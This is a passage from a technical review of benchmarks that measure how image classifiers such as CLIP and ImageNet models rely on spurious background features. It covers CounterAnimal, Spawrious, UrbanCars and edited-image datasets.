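Larger CLIP models had smaller drops. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the ViT-bigG/14, the largest. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, about five times as much data, reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for the ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for the ViT-L/14. Better data helped more. The ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a heavily filtered web collection, dropped 9.4 points, compared with 16.0 for the one trained on LAION-2B. Models with higher accuracy on the easy photographs tend to have smaller drops anyway, but Wang and colleagues report that size and data quality still helped after they accounted for this.

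Surprisingly, ImageNet models dropped less than CLIP models with the same type of network. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10.0 points, while the five CLIP versions lost between 14.4 and 20.9. But the size of the advantage depends on which models are compared. On both the easy and the hard photographs, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and the CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B have almost the same accuracy.

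### Letting an ImageNet model choose the groups

CounterAnimal is biased against CLIP. Wang and colleagues wanted to find CLIP's shortcuts, so they used a CLIP model as the surrogate model, the one whose errors determine which images enter the test set. Other CLIP models probably make some of the same errors, which makes the comparison with ImageNet models unfair.

Their first reply is that the drop appears in every CLIP model they report in the main comparison, including models with other architectures and training data. It ranges from 6.6 to 24.2 points for models not used to choose the groups. The surrogate's drop of 30.2 points is clearly inflated. It shrank to 23.5 points when they replaced the single sentence per class with an average over 80 phrasings, and they conclude that the selection mostly overfitted the sentence rather than the model. That is only partly convincing, because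 the drops also shrank for the other ViT-B/32 models. The surrogate's drop exceeded the largest of theirs by 6.0 points with the single sentence and still by 3.2 points with the 80 phrasings. They also concede that the selection overfitted the surrogate for some classes. For example, the surrogate did 17 points worse on beavers on grass than on beavers in water, but a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data did 9 points better on grass.

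On CounterAnimal-I, the better test, the comparison tends to reverse. The ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 dropped 22.9 points, and the CLIP versions dropped just under 20. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn different shortcuts from each kind of training data. The CounterAnimal results therefore don't show that CLIP is generally less robust than ImageNet models, since the ranking depends on which model was used to choose the groups.

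The two versions differ mainly in how the ImageNet models performed. Averaged over five sets of training data, the drop for CLIP ViT-B/16 models was 17.6 points on CounterAnimal and 17.0 on CounterAnimal-I, and for ViT-L/14 models it was 13.7 and 14.0. The drop for the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 rose from 10.0 to 18.4. If CLIP's poor results on CounterAnimal came only from using a CLIP model to choose the groups, its drops should have shrunk when an ImageNet model was used instead, but at these two sizes they barely changed. The comparison is rough, since the two versions may not contain the same classes or photographs. But it suggests that the ImageNet models looked good on CounterAnimal partly because none of them was used to choose the groups.

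### Why captions do not prevent shortcuts

Wang and colleagues also argue that training on captions does not by itself prevent a model from learning a shortcut. They analyse a simplified case with two classes, in which each picture has one feature for the object and one for the background:

object feature ~ N(*μ*ₒ*y*, *σ*ₒ²), background feature ~ N(*μ*ᵦ*a*, *σ*ᵦ²)

The class *y* and the background type *a* are each +1 or −1, and they match with probability *p*. The proof assumes that *p* is close to 1, that *μ*ₒ = 1, that the background feature is less noisy than the object feature, and that *μ*ᵦ is at least 1 + *σ*ₒ²/2. Under these conditions, a simplified CLIP model has an error of at least about one half when object and background don't match, so it does no better than guessing on those pictures. Because the proof assumes that the background gives the stronger signal, it shows that captions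 can fail to prevent the shortcut, but not how often real CLIP models learn it.

Wang and colleagues found the same with coloured backgrounds. They gave each of nine kinds of object its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures. Before this training, OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50 had 69.7% accuracy on the familiar colour pairings and 68.3% when the objects appeared on other classes' colours. Further training with captions changed these scores to 95.7% and 0.8%, while training with ordinary labels instead gave 94.4% and 5.3%. For a ViT-B/16, captions worked better than labels on the swapped colours, with 21.0% accuracy compared with 1.3%, but the caption-trained model still lost 77 points on them.

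### How much of the gap comes from backgrounds

Every model in the comparison classified the same photographs. If the photographs on hard backgrounds also show the animals from worse angles, all models will do worse on them, whatever they have learned about backgrounds. Two reanalyses from 2025 tried to separate these causes.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked at which part of each photograph led CLIP to its answer. They grouped the patches of a photograph into clusters that the network represents in similar ways. They then blocked the network from using one cluster at a time, and measured how much the match between the photograph and the class name fell. If blocking cluster *k* lowers the match by Δ*s*ₖ, its importance is

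*w*ₖ = Δ*s*ₖ / Σⱼ Δ*s*ⱼ

For each error, they computed a map of these weights for the class CLIP wrongly predicted. A segmentation model, which divides pictures into objects and background, outlined the animal. If the important parts were mainly in the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted class and the correct one look alike.

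The CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set, and confusions between similar-looking classes made up 60.4% overall. These percentages must be shares of the errors, since 60.4% is higher than the error rate in either set. If so, background-driven errors affected 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets.

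This method assumes that the segmentation model outlines the animal correctly, that GPT-4o rates similarity accurately, and that blocking a cluster shows how much the network used it. Agarwal and colleagues have good evidence for the last assumption. When they removed the parts of a picture that their maps rated most important, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than when they chose the parts using any of the earlier methods they tried.

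The larger problem is the assumption that an error caused by the background will show up as reliance on the background. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M recognised 82.1% of water snakes in water and 13.5% on the ground. Without the water it depends on, a model may predict another snake based on the animal's markings. The method would count this as a confusion between similar species, even though the missing water caused it.

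Counting only errors also leaves out correct answers that depend on the background. Agarwal and colleagues show one themselves, a water ouzel that CLIP recognised from the water around it. Such answers raise accuracy on the easy photographs and so widen the gap. The nearly equal shares are good evidence that CLIP rarely mistakes a background for some other animal, but weaker evidence that backgrounds contribute little to the gap. (Their paper also introduces COVAR, a set of edited images that varies the background separately from factors such as scale and viewpoint.)

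*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) removes the backgrounds with a method called OCCAM, which uses a segmentation model to divide a photograph into regions. For each region, OCCAM replaces everything else with grey, crops the picture around the region and enlarges the crop. CLIP then classifies the region for which the correct class has the highest probability, usually the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole gap between the easy and hard photographs, removing them should close it.

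It closed part of the gap for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, from 15.0 points to 8.5. The gap barely changed for two other models, staying at around 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B and around 6 for a ViT-H/14 trained on another filtered collection. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the hard photographs may simply be harder by about 8 to 10 points. They also cite AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2, but this is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background.

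Using the correct label to pick the region could give the method an unfair advantage, because it might pick a patch of water that suggests "water snake". Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 Waterbirds images and found that the method picked something other than the bird in five. On CounterAnimal, a version that picks the region without the label left a gap of 8.8 points, close to the 8.5 points left when the label is used.

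The quality of the outlines matters more. With a different segmentation method, the remaining gap was 12.7 points, so better outlines might bring it below 8.5. But cropping also makes small animals larger, so if the animals are smaller in the hard photographs, part of the improvement comes from the change in size and not from removing the background.

Some properties of the animals themselves change with the background, and no mask can remove them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that pose is one reason for the errors on flamingos. The easy group is on water, and the hard group is against the sky, where a bird is usually flying. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans probably look different in the grass photographs than in the snow photographs, because both are white in winter and brownish in summer. This might explain why CLIP did much worse on arctic foxes on grass even though grass was about as common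 as snow in the LAION search.

### The spurious feature without the object

Another way to avoid this problem is to leave the animal out. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) collected photographs that show a spurious feature but not the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. If a classifier labels such a photograph "hummingbird", the bird's pose and plumage can't be the reason. ImageNet's test set can't reveal this failure, because its hummingbird photographs are supposed to contain hummingbirds.

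To find the features, they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because visualisations of such a network are easier for people to interpret. For each class, they split the network's score into a sum of components, each of which captures one way in which the training photographs of that class vary:

*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σₗ *α*ₗ(*x*) + constant

Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the score of image *x* for class *k*, and *α*ₗ(*x*) is the contribution of component *l*. The researchers changed a plain grey image to make one component as large as possible, which shows what the component responds to. For one hummingbird component, this produced a bird feeder with no bird. One researcher reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the findings. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes, including graffiti for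 freight cars and eucalyptus leaves for koalas.

The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of these features with 75 photographs each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the object, and at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had to predict the class anyway. For hummingbirds, the score is the chance that a classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random ImageNet test photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of a feeder without one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't separate the two groups scores 0.5.

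The ResNet-50 used to find the features scored 0.630 on average over the 100 classes. A ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes scored 0.803, and one first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, scored 0.910. The larger collection likely helped because it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A CLIP ViT-L/14 with further training on ImageNet scored 0.912, so its web-scale training gave it no clear advantage over training on ImageNet-21k.

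A classifier that must choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has no correct label for an empty feeder, and "hummingbird" may be the most sensible of the wrong ones. Errors are more worrying when a correct label was available. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder that all four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Fountains with water jets were likewise often labelled "fireboat".

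The test disadvantages the four classifiers used to help choose its photographs, and probably similar models too. The scores are therefore more reliable as evidence that the failures exist than as a ranking of models.

Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores, without retraining the network. The ResNet-50's score rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. This result links its errors to those components much more directly than a difference in accuracy between two sets of photographs could.

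### Sorting the photographs ImageNet already has

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, needed no new photographs. They also started from a network trained to resist small changes. For each ImageNet class, people examined the five internal units that contributed most to the class score and judged whether each responded to the object or to something else. They found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The spuriosity of picture *x* for class *c* is then the average activation of the class's spurious units, measured in standard deviations from the class mean:

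spuriosity(*x*, *c*) = (1/|*S*(*c*)|) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − *μ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

*S*(*c*) is the set of spurious units for class *c*, *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of unit *i*, and *μ*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. A photograph of an otter surrounded by rippling water gets a high value, while one of an otter on land gets a low value.

They compared each model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photographs of each class. All 89 models were 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious features were absent. Different models tended to have their largest drops on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' per-class drops. This suggests that the shortcuts a model learns depend more on the training data than on the type of network.

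CLIP models with no further training on ImageNet were unusually robust, doing better on the low-ranked photographs than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. The CounterAnimal paper criticized this pattern, in which CLIP looks good on features that came from an ImageNet-trained network.

In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning models did worse when the spurious feature was present. The most striking case Wang, Moayeri and colleagues describe is car wheels, where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the high-ranked photographs because these show a lot of the car and the models answered with a type of car. Many of the photographs in such classes contain several objects, so the label is only one of the possible right answers. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked photographs contained objects from more than one class, compared with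 8% of the low-ranked ones. A small or negative gap therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the feature.

A retraining experiment suggests that the spurious features matter, though low-ranked photographs could also be harder for unrelated reasons. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layer of five models on the 100 lowest-ranked training photographs of each class. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs, or on ones the model had misclassified, didn't close the gap. If the low-ranked photographs were merely difficult, retraining on other difficult photographs should have helped too.

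Photographs can expose blind spots without image generation, but a gap in accuracy does not identify its cause. Comparing photographs that match in pose, size and coat colour could show how much of CounterAnimal's gap comes from backgrounds, but the dataset's labels record only the animal and the background.

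## Generated datasets with a known correlation built in

Researchers who make their own training images can choose how often each background accompanies each class. With a model like CLIP, nobody knows exactly how many training images showed, for example, an arctic fox on snow. The researchers train a model on their images, then test it on images that break or reverse the pairing. If the model's errors follow the new backgrounds, they know it learned to do so from the training images. Waterbirds uses this design, with photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. A text-to-image generator can produce whole scenes, so the light on the animal can match the light around it.

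### Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious because they considered Waterbirds and CelebA too easy and simple. GroupDRO had already reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy, and balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty. Both datasets have only two classes, so a model that guesses gets half of the images right, and each spurious attribute goes with a single label. However, the datasets are easy only for the best methods, since the methods Bell and colleagues compared averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds.

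The classes in Spawrious are bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis, and the backgrounds are beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. The caption filter left few images without a visible dog. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) later ran a segmentation model on the images and found a dog in more than 99.9% of them. In the exceptions, the dog was usually tiny. Neither the caption filter nor the segmentation check confirms the breed.

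In the one-to-one design, each breed has a background of its own and all four share one more. These are the pairings at the hard level:

| Breed | First training set | Second training set | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | desert |
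| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | jungle |

A model that uses only the background would answer "bulldog" for jungle, "dachshund" for mountain, "labrador" for snow and "corgi" for desert, and would guess for beach. Across the two training sets, it would be right on the 92% of images that show a breed on its own background and on a quarter of the remaining 8%, for a total accuracy of 94%. It would score 0% on the test set, where every breed appears on another breed's background. The share of images with a breed's own background differs between the training sets to help methods that look for unstable correlations, because the change is a sign that the background is unreliable.

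In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds. At the hard level in the paper's table, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and snow, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. Every training image follows this pattern, so a model can get them all right by using the background to narrow four breeds to two and the dog's appearance only to choose between those two. It has to learn how bulldogs differ from dachshunds, but not how they differ from labradors. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds, so this model would get every test image wrong.

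Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how well a standard model did on different pairings, most of which came from a random search, rather than by any theory. At the one-to-one medium level, the corgis in the test stand on snow, which appears in no training image, so a quarter of that test measures how the model handles an unfamiliar background rather than a misleading one.

Lynch and colleagues trained two sizes of ResNet, both already trained on ImageNet, with six methods. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

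| Method | What it adds to standard training | One-to-one hard, ResNet-50 | Many-to-many hard, ResNet-50 | All six tests, ResNet-50 | All six tests, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 71.3 | 58.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| GroupDRO | More weight for groups with larger errors | 77.0 | 60.9 | 72.6 | 63.5 |
| IRM | A penalty if the training sets call for different final layers | 74.9 | 60.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
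| CORAL | A penalty if feature means and covariances differ between the sets | 79.7 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |
| CausIRL | A penalty on the distance between mixtures of the sets' features | 80.4 | 68.9 | 77.2 | 70.5 |
| MMD-AAE | Another penalty on feature differences, plus an adversarial autoencoder | 72.7 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

All six methods scored 98–99% on new images that kept the training pairings, so the networks could recognise the breeds when the backgrounds matched those in training. The errors also suggest that the networks relied on the backgrounds. At the one-to-one hard level, the standard model's most common mistake was to label dachshunds as labradors, and the dachshunds in that test stand on snow, the background paired with labradors in training. The ranking of methods is less certain, because MMD-AAE came first with the smaller network but did no better than standard training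 with the larger one.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later papers report much higher scores, partly because standard training improved. For a ResNet-50 at the one-to-one hard level, standard training scored 71.3% in 2023, 79.6% in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), and 87.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's experiments. That spread of almost 17 points is larger than any method's advantage at this level in the 2023 table, which was at most 9 points, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

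| Experiment (ResNet-50 unless noted) | One-to-one hard, average | One-to-one hard, worst group | Many-to-many hard, average | Many-to-many hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alavi, standard training | 79.6 | 55.1 | 61.3 | 34.1 |
| Alavi, training on generated edits | 89.1 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 46.5 |
| Roder and Schweighofer, standard training | 87.9 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 51.3 |
| Roder and Schweighofer, background swapping | 92.7 | 81.4 | 85.7 | 64.3 |
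| Roder and Schweighofer, CLIP ViT-bigG/14 with no Spawrious training | 91.9 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 79.9 |

Background swapping cuts the dogs out of the training images, fills the holes, and pastes the dogs onto other backgrounds. It has the highest averages of the trained models here, but Alavi's edits produced larger gains over standard training at both levels. The model trained with background swapping still misclassified more than a third of the worst group at the many-to-many hard level.

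The many-to-many scores from 2023 may not belong in the same comparison. Roder and Schweighofer, who followed the official Spawrious code, found that it gives the difficulty names to different pairings than the paper does. The paper also seems to contradict itself. Its table lists bulldogs on snow in the hard-level training images, but its example of a hard-level error is a bulldog on snow that the model mistook for a labrador because labradors had appeared on snow in training. That example fits the pairings the table lists as easy.

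Roder and Schweighofer also made their own dataset, Spurious Vehicles, with FLUX, a newer generator. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in four settings, with many-to-many pairings between vehicles and settings. Standard training scored 37.9% on average and background swapping scored 95.3%. Both methods trained on images of the same vehicles, so the original pairing of vehicles and settings must have caused most of the failure. The dataset has only 4,096 images for training and testing together, which may be one reason standard training did so badly.

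### Why one spurious feature is not enough

A photograph usually contains several features that could mislead a model, and training that reduces reliance on one of them can increase reliance on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to measure this. Each image shows a car in the centre, a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and a background, such as an alley or a forest road. The model has to classify the car as urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The images are pasted together from photographs, but the design is the same as in Spawrious.

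In the training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the images, or about 20 of the 8,000 listed in the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). The test images contain every combination equally often. Li and colleagues report how much accuracy on each kind of mismatch differs from the average, which they weight by the training proportions.

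| Method | Labels available | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Background | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| GroupDRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Standard | Object | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
| GroupDRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Standard | Both | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

(Standard training used the labels only to decide when to stop.)

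With background labels, GroupDRO cut the background gap by 10 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it narrowed the object gap but widened the background gap. Worst-group accuracy alone would not have revealed this tradeoff, because it would have risen. When GroupDRO had only background labels, accuracy on the worst group, images with both mismatches, rose from 29.3% to 39.5%, while accuracy on images with only a mismatched object fell from 86.5% to 69.1%.

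Methods that infer the labels have the same problem. JTT trains a model briefly, then gives more weight in a second round to the images the model got wrong, on the assumption that a spurious feature caused those errors. On UrbanCars, the standard model relies mostly on the background after one pass through the data, and about equally on the background and the object after two. JTT with one pass reduced the background gap to 8.1 points and increased the object gap to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap grew to 23.3 points and the object gap shrank to 5.3.

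Alavi explains the effect with a simplified linear model in which the features' contributions add up. A feature that agrees with the label in a share *ρ* of the training images has strength

*s* = ln [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)]

The margin of a test image is the strength of the real object, plus the strengths of the spurious features that agree with the label, minus the strengths of those that disagree. The model classifies the image correctly if the margin is positive. Training that removes reliance on a feature sets that feature's strength to zero.

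In UrbanCars, the background and the second object each have strength ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Suppose the car's shape points to the right label in 90% of the training images, which gives it a strength of 2.2. The margins are then:

| Test image | Standard training | After removing reliance on the background |
|---|---|---|
| Background and object both match | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Only the background is mismatched | 2.2 | 5.1 |
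| Only the object is mismatched | 2.2 | −0.7 |
| Both are mismatched | −3.7 | −0.7 |

The prediction in the third row changes from right to wrong because the matching background had been cancelling out the misleading object. A test that varies only the background contains just the first two rows. In those rows, the correction removes the difference in results between matching and mismatched backgrounds, so it looks completely successful. To find the new failure, the test must include images where the second feature conflicts with the label, and its makers can include those only if they have thought of that feature.

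Real networks are not linear, but Alavi's experiments support the explanation. In one, Alavi added a watermark as a second spurious feature to a version of Waterbirds. Training on swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. It also lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark and a matching background from 97.3% to 93.5%, a loss that would not show up on ordinary Waterbirds. In a harsher experiment, Alavi added eight features to small pictures of cats and dogs and removed reliance on four. Accuracy on images where only some of the other four were misleading fell by 42 points.

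Researchers can do much better when they know all the features. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with the car, object and background in separate image layers, then trained on images with random backgrounds and objects. This shrank all three gaps to about 2 points or less. Li and colleagues reduced them to between 2 and 6 points by training a separate final layer for each feature. Both methods require a list of the features, or at least a way to edit each one.

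### ImageNet-W, a correlation nobody planted

Li and colleagues also found a spurious feature that ImageNet models had learned from ordinary photographs. Many training images in the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, probably because carton factories put their names on the pictures. No carton image in the validation set has one, so the standard test can't show whether a model relies on the watermark. To make ImageNet-W, Li and colleagues added a transparent watermark to every validation image.

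With a watermark across the middle of each picture, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because the watermark also obscures the object, which can lower accuracy by itself. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 0.01 points, so wrong "carton" answers can explain little of the loss. Its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 points. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in LAION too, which suggests how CLIP models could have learned the same association.

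ImageNet-W gives weaker support for the idea that fixing one shortcut worsens another. Training on repainted textures increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. In the clearest case, a ViT-B/16 was first trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, and then only its final layer was retrained on ImageNet. Its gain on cartons was 18 points, compared with 26 for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet, but changing the background's class on ImageNet-9 lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the other model.

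### Rendered scenes

A text prompt gives only loose control over an image. Someone who asks for a corgi on snow and then a corgi in a jungle will usually get two different corgis, at different sizes and in different light. With a 3D renderer, a researcher can keep the same animal in the same position and change only the setting or the lighting. The researcher also knows for certain what the object is, because they chose the file it was rendered from. Photorealistic Unreal Graphics (PUG), a family of datasets that Bordes and colleagues released in 2023, was rendered this way with the Unreal Engine, a video game engine.

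But rendered datasets are harder to extend because they need 3D models. Adding a fifth dog breed to Spawrious requires a new word in the prompt, while adding one to a rendered dataset requires at least one new model, and several if the dogs are to vary as real ones do. With a single model per breed, a network could learn to recognise that one dog and still fail on others. Rendering is therefore better for measuring the effect of position or light on a few objects, while text-to-image generation is better for covering many kinds of scene.

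### Planted and learned correlations

Experiments with a planted correlation show what a training method does when the data contain that correlation. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, increased the background gap on UrbanCars from 15.3 to 45.0 points. Roder and Schweighofer found a similar effect on Spawrious, where combining CutMix with two other strong alterations lowered accuracy at the one-to-one hard level from 87.9% to 52.3%. On ImageNet, however, Li and colleagues found that CutMix increased the accuracy lost when the background's class changed only from 5.2 to 5.7 points. They retrained only the final layer in that test, so the comparison isn't exact, but a method that has a large effect on a planted correlation need not have a large effect on a natural one.

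These experiments also can't show which correlations a model has picked up from the web. CLIP, for example, scored about 92% on the hard levels of Spawrious, but it never trained on the planted pairings, so the scores don't show that it can ignore a planted correlation. The same CLIP model scored only 60.0% on Waterbirds. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that web data contain many dogs and no strong link between these breeds and these backgrounds, unlike the link between waterbirds and water. A high Spawrious score therefore reveals little about whether CLIP depends on water to recognise a water snake.

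Even when a model trains on the planted pairings, its earlier training affects the result. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) used the one-to-one hard pairings with several networks that had first learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 scored 81% on the test and MoCo-v3 scored 37%. The researchers then compressed the training data into a few artificial images for each network. The images made with DINOv2 showed recognisable breeds, but those made with MoCo-v3 showed only the backgrounds clearly. The planted correlation was the same for both, so the difference must come from what the networks could already represent.

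A generator can also add correlations that nobody planned, as Dünkel and colleagues conceded about their own images. If dogs come out smaller in snow scenes, for example, researchers will attribute errors caused by the dogs' size to the background. But if corgis always come out in a certain photographic style, the model can identify them by that style in both training and test images, and it will look more robust than it is.

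Researchers could check for the first problem by moving the same dog to another background, but Spawrious images have no separate layers for dogs and backgrounds. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) therefore outlines each dog automatically and builds a new background from another image, keeping the dog's original pixels, position and pose.

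## Changing one feature of an image at a time

A paired edit compares a photograph with an altered copy of itself. Researchers take, for example, a photograph of a polar bear on snow, replace the snow with a living room, and run the same classifier on both versions. The bear's pose, size and fur should be identical, so they can't explain a difference in the results. Over a whole test set,

effect = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the edited copies

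If a classifier's accuracy drops when photographs are given new backgrounds, the drop measures the effect of the background only if the edit changes nothing else. But a diffusion model that edits a photograph may redraw all of it, including the object being classified. To measure the effect of this redrawing, researchers make a control edit, which puts the photograph through the same process but keeps its usual background. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right, 85 of the control edits, and 70 of the copies with new backgrounds. Accuracy falls by 20 points in total, but redrawing accounts for 5 of them, which leaves 15 for the background.

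A control edit can't catch side effects that come only with a particular change. Image editors, like classifiers, learn correlations from their training data. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an editor meant to make faces look older that also put dark patches on some women's chins, because age and beards go together in the pictures of men. A control edit that left the women's ages alone would show no patches. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes single edits that change hair colour, gender and makeup at once. Both papers use edited images to explain a classifier's decisions, not to build a benchmark, but a benchmark would have the same problem.

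### Dataset Interfaces, LANCE and ImageNet-E

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, give an example of an unintended change. They asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of the resulting plates. The main cause was the missing food, not the grass. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were almost always empty.

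They fixed this with textual inversion, which teaches an image generator a new "word" for each class. The word is a list of numbers, adjusted so that the generator reproduces the class's training photographs as closely as possible. On images generated with the learned word for "plate", the classifier scored 90% for plain pictures, 75% for plates in the grass, and 6% for empty plates. They also photographed real plates, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, to confirm that the missing food was the problem.

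The tool has a partial control, because it compares generated pictures with and without a change. But the pictures are not matched pairs, since the generator makes a new one each time. A CLIP filter also removed about 7% of the plain pictures and 40% of those "in the water". If the filter tended to remove difficult pictures, the classifiers would look more robust than they are.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs. One model writes a caption, a language model changes one element of it, such as the background or an adjective, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. The study used 15 ImageNet classes for which models rely heavily on context. In one case, a ResNet-50 stopped recognising a dog sled when the huskies pulling it were changed to schnauzers, a change that none of the established benchmarks includes.

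As a control, Prabhu and colleagues redrew each photograph from its unchanged caption. This changed the accuracy of the four models they tested by at most 0.4 points, while the targeted edits lowered it by 4.2 to 8.0 points. However, redrawing hardly alters a photograph, so we can learn little from this control about the damage a large edit can do. They also replaced random words in the captions, which moved the pictures about as far from the originals as the targeted edits did, as measured by FID, a standard distance between image collections. The targeted edits lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.8 points more than the random ones did.

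Wrong labels could explain some of the rest. One edit that turned a typewriter into a stapler also removed the space bar, the object to be recognised. Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. That sample is small, but if 5% of the labels are wrong, they could account for most of a 6-point drop. The drop also compares the average over all edits with the average over all originals, rather than each edit with its own original, so a photograph with three edits counts three times in the first average and once in the second.

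Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, keep the animal's own pixels. They start from 4,352 photographs in 373 animal classes and alter each in 11 ways. At every step of the denoising, they put the original animal back using its outline, so that the diffusion model mostly changes the background. They steer the background towards more or less detail by raising or lowering

complexity = Σ |*F*(*x*)|

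where *F*(*x*) is the Fourier transform of the image, which splits it into fine and coarse patterns. Their control adds noise to the photograph and removes it without any steering.

The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. COVAR, a more recent dataset, has no published control edit.

| Edit | ResNet-50, control | ResNet-50, edit | CLIP, control | CLIP, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
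| LANCE, one element of the caption | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-E, busier background | 2.0 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| ImageNet-E, plainer background | 2.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 11.6 |
| COVAR, 20 new backgrounds | – | – | not reported | 23.8 |

On busier backgrounds, CLIP loses 10.4 points and the ResNet-50 loses 11.4 once the control is subtracted. Without that subtraction, CLIP seems to do worse than the ResNet-50, because part of its loss came from redrawing the images rather than from sensitivity to backgrounds.

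Even the corrected loss doesn't show that a model relies on a spurious feature, because a busy background can make an animal harder to see. The plainer backgrounds are better evidence because they should make the animal easier to see, yet both models still lost more than 5 points on them after the correction. A likely reason is that the plain backgrounds lacked something the models had used.

The choice of baseline matters for the other edits too. Li, Chen and colleagues moved only animals they had already shrunk to 5% of the picture. The ResNet-50's score fell 21.3 points when the animal was shrunk and 26.5 points when it was also moved to a random position, so the move added about 5 points to the drop.

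### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR after their reanalysis of CounterAnimal. They chose 33 ImageNet classes, from slugs to suspension bridges, and used 50 photographs of each. They then instructed an image-editing model called Emu2 to change only the background, putting every object into 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. This produced 33,000 pictures.

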